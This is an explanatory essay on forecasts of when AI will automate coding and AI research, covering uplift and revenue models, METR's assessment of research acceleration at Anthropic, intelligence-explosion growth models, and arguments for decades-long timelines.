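The model's one assumption is that *U* − 1, the part of the uplift that AI adds, grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift and *d* is the doubling time of *U* − 1, then after *t* months the added part is (*U* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to *U*\* − 1, where *U*\* is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, gives the wait:

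*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are *U* = 2, *d* = 5 months and *U*\* = 20. The added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Uplift today (*U*) | Doubling time (*d*) | Wait until *U*\* = 20 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
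| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | April 2030 |

With the doubling time fixed at five months, the forecast for an Automated Coder still ranges from 13 to 44 months, depending on how useful AI is to engineers today. Two people could therefore agree on the pace of progress and on what an Automated Coder is, yet make forecasts two and a half years apart.

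Each value of *U* in the table has some evidence behind it. The value of 4 is the geometric mean of the answers in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 also draws on a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI made AI research staff 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's estimate covers all their work, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

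Errors in *U* affect the forecast most when *U* is small. Raising *U* from 1.04 to 1.2 increases the uplift fivefold, from 4% to 20%, and brings the date forward by nearly a year, while raising *U* from 2 to 2.2 brings it forward by about six weeks. Small uplifts are also hard to measure accurately, because differences between programming jobs can easily hide a 4% gain.

The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which the average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. But the later survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when the trend predicted, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses five months,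 partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose impression is that uplift grows more slowly.

The threshold of 20 is also a judgement. The group's full model gives a median of 32, because by the time AI can handle the hardest coding tasks it will be doing the easier ones extremely fast. The group lowered this to 20 because the model leaves out the possibility that AIs will do some coding less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead would add only three and a half months to the central forecast. This low sensitivity to the threshold is the main advantage of uplift over time horizons, where the threshold could be anything from a year to more than a century.

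### Revenue and the combined model

The full AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Time horizon, uplift and revenue are three ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level, based on trends in chips and research staff and on AI's own contribution to research.

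The uplift version takes two inputs, today's uplift and its current doubling time. The model represents coding as a range of tasks from easy to hard, and the share that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. The two inputs determine the curve, which shows when AI can do the whole range. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first and then faster as the Automated Coder approaches, so the simple formula leaves out some acceleration.

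The revenue version starts from the leading AI developer's annual revenue, which Lifland and colleagues relate to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. They extend this relationship and guess how much the leading company would be earning just after building an Automated Coder.

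Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year now and the guess is $1 trillion. At tenfold annual growth, the wait is one year. Lifland and colleagues use a central range of five to seven times a year for the current growth rate, which would make the wait 14 to 17 months, but they expect growth to slow soon.

Revenue is at least an objective measure, and customers who pay for an AI agent presumably find it useful. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. But revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a company moving chips from research to serving customers, and a price war could cut revenue while the models improved. The guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn is also hard to justify, since nobody has seen such a company.

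Each author then chooses weights for the three methods, with the most on uplift, and applies them to the methods' probabilities rather than their dates. If uplift gave a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, time horizon 50% and revenue 40%, then respective weights of 50%, 30% and 20% would give a combined chance of 53%.

The published forecasts also include adjustments by hand. Lifland moves the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead's results from the model showed a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures overconfident and cut them to 60% and 80%.

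| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, spring 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 10% to 90% range, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The shift in spring came partly from data. METR had issued its new suite, and recent models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon requirement from three years to one. This was a change of opinion, and it would account for about six months of the shift if the horizon kept doubling every four months.

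Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and read the same evidence, but their median forecasts are more than two years apart. Their 90th-percentile dates differ by forty years because Lifland assigns a much higher probability to some obstacle that the trends do not show.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, unstated aims and results that somebody has to judge. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when reviewers assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

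Evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI published internal measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

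Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio of 33 would have a limited effect on a forecast, because it equals about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and a forecaster who requires a very long horizon has already allowed for some of it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continued, the benchmark trend would overstate how fast horizons are growing as well as how long they are now.

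Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and an 80% horizon is sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of a company's requests were impossible as written, an AI that completed 90% of the others would succeed at only 76.5% overall, missing the 80% mark even on short tasks. Naam considers this objection, and also that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies that published data. Even so, the company figures are a good reason to doubt that an AI with a benchmark horizon of a week can do a week of an engineer's job.

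### Self-reports and shared guesses

Uplift avoids the problem of tidy tasks because it concerns real work at the companies that matter for the forecast. But the figures that imply the earliest dates come from employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. An engineer may honestly report a fourfold gain after using AI to write many small tools that nobody would otherwise have written, even though the important software is finished only somewhat sooner.

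Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the estimated growth rate is still right unless the bias has also been growing. This holds if people overstate the added part of the uplift (the amount above 1) by a constant factor. If everyone reports three times the true figure, a reported rise from 0.25 to 3 is really a rise from about 0.08 to 1, which is still twelvefold. Today's uplift would then be 2 instead of 4, and the forecast date would be about eight months later at a five-month doubling time. However, the bias could well have grown over those months, as enthusiasm for coding agents spread and Anthropic's business came to depend on them.

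The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. How much confidence the agreement should add depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. If each method's date has a typical error of 12 months and the errors are unrelated, averaging the three dates cuts the typical error to about seven months (12/√3). If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging cuts it only to about 11 months.

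The three dates are probably highly correlated. One person guessed the horizon requirement, the final uplift and the final revenue, and someone who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 may find numbers that lead there more plausible. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift figures. They acknowledge that they may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The three methods also use the same projection of effective compute, so an error in that projection would move all three dates together.

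Within three months the forecasts had erred in the other direction, by expecting too little speedup from AI. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic, and even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of an effect that large below 4%. In response, Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward again.

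## How AI that does AI research would shorten the wait

How much closer AI's help with AI research brings AGI depends on whether the speed-up feeds on itself.

Suppose a researcher has an idea for getting a model to learn more from the same data. The researcher writes code to test it, trains small models with and without the change, and studies the results. If the idea works, the company uses it in its next large model. That model writes better code and may be better at picking ideas, so the next improvement takes less time to find. If AI comes to do most of this work, progress could become rapid and self-reinforcing, which is called an intelligence explosion.

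Faster coding alone would not speed up research that much. If a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding 20 times as fast, which is the uplift Kokotajlo expects from an Automated Coder, the week's work takes 21 hours and research goes 1.9 times as fast. The general limit, discussed under a post by METR's Thomas Kwa, is that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, even instant coding can only double the output. To speed up research further, AI also has to choose and interpret experiments, as a Superhuman AI Researcher would.

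### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A simple growth model shows what happens next. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let *S* be software efficiency, the amount of AI work each chip delivers, and *C* the total research done so far. Then

*S* = *C*^*r* and d*C*/d*t* = *kS*

where *k* is a constant. The first equation makes *r* the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. It also allows for ideas becoming harder to find, because each further improvement of the same proportion takes as much research as all the earlier ones put together. The second equation means that AIs on more efficient software get through more research each month.

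Each doubling of total research takes 2/2^*r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of total research more than doubles software efficiency.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. In the accelerating case below, each doubling of research triples efficiency (*r* ≈ 1.6). The AIs then have twice as much research to do but work three times as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 × 2/3 = 8 months. In the fading case, each doubling raises efficiency by only 50% (*r* ≈ 0.6), so the next doubling takes 12 × 2/1.5 = 16 months.

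| Doubling of total research | Accelerating: months taken | Accelerating: efficiency afterwards | Fading: months taken | Fading: efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 3 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Second | 8 | 9 | 16 | 2.3 |
| Third | 5.3 | 27 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 81 | 28 | 5.1 |

The accelerating rounds can never total more than 36 months, however many there are (12/(1 − 2/3)), so in theory efficiency becomes infinite after three years. Software efficiency must have some limit, but AI could improve enormously before reaching it. In the fading case AI also keeps improving, but four rounds take six and a half years and raise efficiency only fivefold. Even a fading loop would bring AGI somewhat closer, because AI would add research that people could not have done by then.

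### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast the loop is running comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and worked roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time staff in total. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

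METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

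The unreleased models matter to this result. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out that reading. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for AI improving AI.)

The figure also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

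METR also estimated that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had mattered more in late 2025. These judgements are much harder for outsiders to check than the index. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

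The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for the 80% figure and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still say that it had found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can therefore examine part of the case that progress has sped up, but they have to trust METR about why.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

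The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

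### What the speed-up implies about researchers

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's two figures, a twofold total speed-up and an 80% share for AI, give about this number if the causes multiply together and the share is measured on a logarithmic scale. AI then contributes a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and everything else 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15. The same calculation for METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone, so the 1.7 is uncertain too.

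Even a modest speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of that progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for further uncertainty.

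Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics, and gives the two equal weight:

rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments keeps growing at its old rate, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much research labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up. After several months of fast progress the easier ideas are gone, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much labour.

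Cotra's figure means that each existing researcher gets ten days' work done every day, which is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff similarly reported that the latest internal models made them about 12 times as fast. This gives Cotra's estimate some support, but it relies on the kind of self-reports that probably exaggerated how much AI sped up coding.

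### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which implies a fast transition. They estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

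They checked the date in several ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
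| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more to research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates based on staff reports might be too early if people overstate how much AI helps them. The six methods are also not fully independent, because nearly all of them depend on METR's assessment or on other figures from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or its index overrates recent models, most of the dates are too early.

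The earliest date comes from the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues ran it with its existing settings and kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In these, AI's research taste is usually already about as good as a typical human researcher's, and automation keeps adding to the pace of research. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They considered different settings and changes to the model's structure, but do not yet know why the original model made so large a speed-up look so unlikely. The filtered results show what the model implies if it is basically right, which is open to doubt after such a large miss.

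Other forecasters have moved towards earlier dates, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow.

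### Experiments need computing power

The growth model assumed that research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency. If experiments matter as much as labour, and the company has a fixed amount of computing power for them, the loop is much weaker. Tripling software efficiency triples the labour, but by Cotra's formula research speeds up only by √3, or about 1.7 times. The second doubling in the accelerating case would then take 12 × 2/1.7 ≈ 14 months instead of eight, and the third would take longer still. Research would keep accelerating only if each doubling of total research more than quadrupled efficiency.

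Labour and computing power might be even harder to substitute for each other. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a week and its staff already have more than 100 ideas worth testing. A million AI researchers could suggest more ideas, but the company would still run 100 experiments. But better researchers might choose the 100 more wisely, learn the same thing from a smaller test, or find a bug before it wastes a week's run. The strength of the loop depends largely on how much computing power they can save in these ways.

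Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that growth in computing power may also explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute growing twice as fast as usual would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers had become much more productive would have good reason to give them more chips. If so, AI is helping researchers less than Cotra's calculation suggests.

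Tadepalli also finds the staff's reports of huge speed-ups implausible. If AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, which looks absurd. The 98% figure assumes that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so one forty-ninth of the staff, each working seven times as fast, would get as much done as the full staff without those models.

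When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, 40% of headcount corresponds to a speed-up of √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already adding, and OpenAI may benefit less from AI than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Still, asking researchers what they would give up for AI seems a better test than asking how many times faster they feel.

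Google DeepMind's recent progress supports a similar view. Its Gemini 4 models caught up with much of the competition even though its internal models had probably been weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as Tadepalli argues. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal AI were already the main source of progress.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's use in research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning models came out during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain why Anthropic sped up again after October 2025. But a new technique can raise the pace for a while, and a forecaster who mistook this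 for a feedback loop would predict AGI too early.

Training runs also cause delays. An improvement to how a large model learns may not help researchers until the company has trained a new model with it, which can take months. If that wait never fell below three months, each round of the accelerating loop would take at least that long. The loop would still triple efficiency every three months, or 81-fold in a year, until it reached some other limit. So training time alone would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Companies can also use some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, without waiting for a new one.

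### The odds of an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed these questions in November. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they mainly disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel gives Erdil's estimate as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10% to 20% over the next three years.

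Erdil attributes the gap to disagreement over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving AI many times over with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data from the outside world. If this worked, a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil does not rule it out but thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability, and gives 2040 as a median date for full automation. Kokotajlo thinks that AI is slightly more likely than not to do all AI research by the end of 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Kokotajlo expects faster research to soon overcome weaknesses such as AI's need for far more data than people require.

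Erdil's and Kokotajlo's odds each combine a judgement about when AI can do all the research with one about what happens afterwards. Suppose both gave a 75% chance that AI research is automated early enough for an explosion before 2029. Erdil's 20% would then imply about a one-in-four chance that the loop is strong enough to cause one (0.2/0.75), and Kokotajlo's figure would imply at least a two-in-three chance (0.5/0.75).

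METR's assessment bears mainly on the first judgement. Tadepalli points out that it provides no evidence on whether an AI that excels at AI research would also master everything else, which might require data from outside the laboratory. Anthropic's results in 2027 should give better evidence of how strong the loop is. If AI does more and more of the research there but progress stays at about twice its old rate, a shortage of computing power for experiments is probably holding progress back. If progress rises to three or four times its old rate without unusual growth in computing power, Erdil's odds will look too low.

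## Why some expect AGI to take decades

Some forecasters put AGI in 2040 or later because they think AI lacks abilities that current training methods cannot supply. Others expect growth in the chips, electricity and money used for AI to slow sharply around 2030, or think that doing every job will take robots and many other inventions besides good software. Doubting that AI will speed up AI research is not enough reason to expect AGI that late, because ordinary progress might produce it sooner.

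### What AI mathematics has refuted

People used to argue that language models could only rearrange what humans had already written, so they would never solve a problem that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. As late as 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive why models with so much knowledge had not made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields.

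This argument no longer holds. AI systems could not reliably add two numbers in 2023, as Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics*, but by September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a model that took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

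A narrower argument for long timelines still holds. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up deep new fields. AI has been best at settling questions that people had already posed precisely, particularly by finding counterexamples.

Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a list of proved conjectures is worth little to them without new concepts. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out by running an experiment. If Patel is right, AI could do most AI research with the talents it has already shown in mathematics. The best reason to doubt this is how AI agents perform when they have to decide what to test.

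### Abilities that still look missing

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents showed poor judgement. The test used the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about precisely controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting faults in a type of neural network. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results.

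The agents ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without human help. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, even though they had more than half their model budget left at the end. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they spotted many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents mainly responded by adding caveats to their papers, although the papers needed better experiments.

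Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Some researchers thought a more tightly controlled set-up would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool, and saw nearly all the same failures. The experiment did not test the stronger models that have since come out.

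A test by Epoch AI supports the same view. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, even with thousands of dollars of computing time.

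These results are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, because people at Anthropic can supply the judgement while AI does the engineering. But a company that still depends on its researchers' judgement does not have a Superhuman AI Researcher, and nobody yet has a trend line for judgement like the one for task length.

Another gap is learning on the job. A new video editor may be of little use in the first week, but after six months knows what the boss dislikes and which cuts keep people watching. A language model usually stops changing once its training ends, so it relies on notes and whatever else fits into its working memory. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes the complaint that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

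Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel argues that AI that is very good at AI research could make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that this would include better learning. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that someone must first turn a vague aim into a score that an AI can't cheat, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that suitable scores exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

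That would be a good measure of fast learning in games. But a player can see the score constantly and start again, while a client who finds a video dull may take weeks to say so and may not know why. Much of the disagreement about dates is over whether skill at learning games carries over to learning from feedback like the client's, which is still an open question.

Machines are further behind in physical skill. Moravec's paradox is the observation that arithmetic is easy for machines but seeing and moving are hard, probably because evolution has been improving animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) extends the idea to office work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but they were less than ten times faster at the research tasks AI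 agents were doing in 2025. Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work closer to what human brains evolved to do.

Even so, Patel reports that in the November conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil predicted that within a year AI would beat any game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If robots still can't fold laundry that fast at the end of 2027, the case that AI will take a long time to do physical work will be stronger than even Erdil supposed.

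### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, by Erdil's figures. If that sum doubled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in 2031, roughly a tenth of world output, and exceed all of world output less than four years later. Growth in spending therefore has to slow at some point, unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then.

Electricity sets a similar limit. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If a company started with one such data centre and its power needs tripled every year, after five years it would need the output of 243 reactors, more than half the number now operating worldwide. More efficient chips would reduce that number, but power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build.

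A shortage of text may slow AI progress less than it first seems, even though the supply of human writing grows far more slowly than companies' training runs have. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, so researchers could make progress without waiting for people to write more. It is harder to see how they would do this for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how an electrician traces a fault in an old house.

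Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need chips. If computing power for training and for experiments grows at the same rate *g*, the horizon grows at the rate

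*γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute, and *λ*/*β* is the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of extra computing power for experiments. All three letters in front of *g* stand for constants, so if computing power grows half as fast, the horizon does too. A slowdown in chips hurts twice, since it also slows the search for better algorithms.

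To check the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as the formula requires over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The team then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

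Recent progress has made the first of those dates obsolete. By November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At the recent pace, that length would double twice in about seven months, so AI could finish tasks of a working month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown matters much more for milestones that AI has not reached by 2030. The formula also leaves out the possibility that AI itself will speed up the search for algorithms.

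The same reasoning can support a short or a long timeline, depending on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of reaching that amount if earlier increases have not. After *n* tenfold increases, the chance of still having no AGI is 0.9^*n*. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the chance of AGI is 10% each year. If it only doubles each year, which is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, the yearly chance falls to about 3%.

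The table starts at the end of 2026, and every row assumes tenfold yearly growth until the end of 2030. The 10% figure is invented.

| Growth each year after 2030 | Yearly chance after 2030 | AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10% | 34% | 77% | 99% | Over 99% | 2033 |
| Doubling | 3% | 34% | 52% | 82% | 93% | 2039 |
| 30% | 1.2% | 34% | 42% | 59% | 72% | 2053 |

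In the bottom row, AGI has a 7.3% chance of arriving during 2030 and a 0.8% chance of arriving during 2031. A forecaster with this view would consider AGI more likely to arrive in the next four years than in the twenty after them, but still have a median arrival year of 2053.

The jump at the end of 2030 is artificially sharp, because growth would slow over several years as one project after another ran short of power or money. AI could also fund its own expansion. If it were doing a tenth of the world's work by 2031, investors might well spend a tenth of the world's output on chips. Limits on inputs therefore strongly support a later date only if AI is still well short of AGI by then.

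### Erdil's route to 2040

Erdil's 2025 essay explains much of the reasoning behind the 2040 median for full automation, though its own median, which covered only remote work, was about 2045.

In the essay, Erdil uses revenue to judge how close AI is to doing all remote work, because benchmarks don't measure this. US workers earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that they could do from home. The worldwide figure is about $20 trillion, after allowing for poorer countries having fewer such jobs. Erdil treats that as the revenue the AI industry would have if it did all remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

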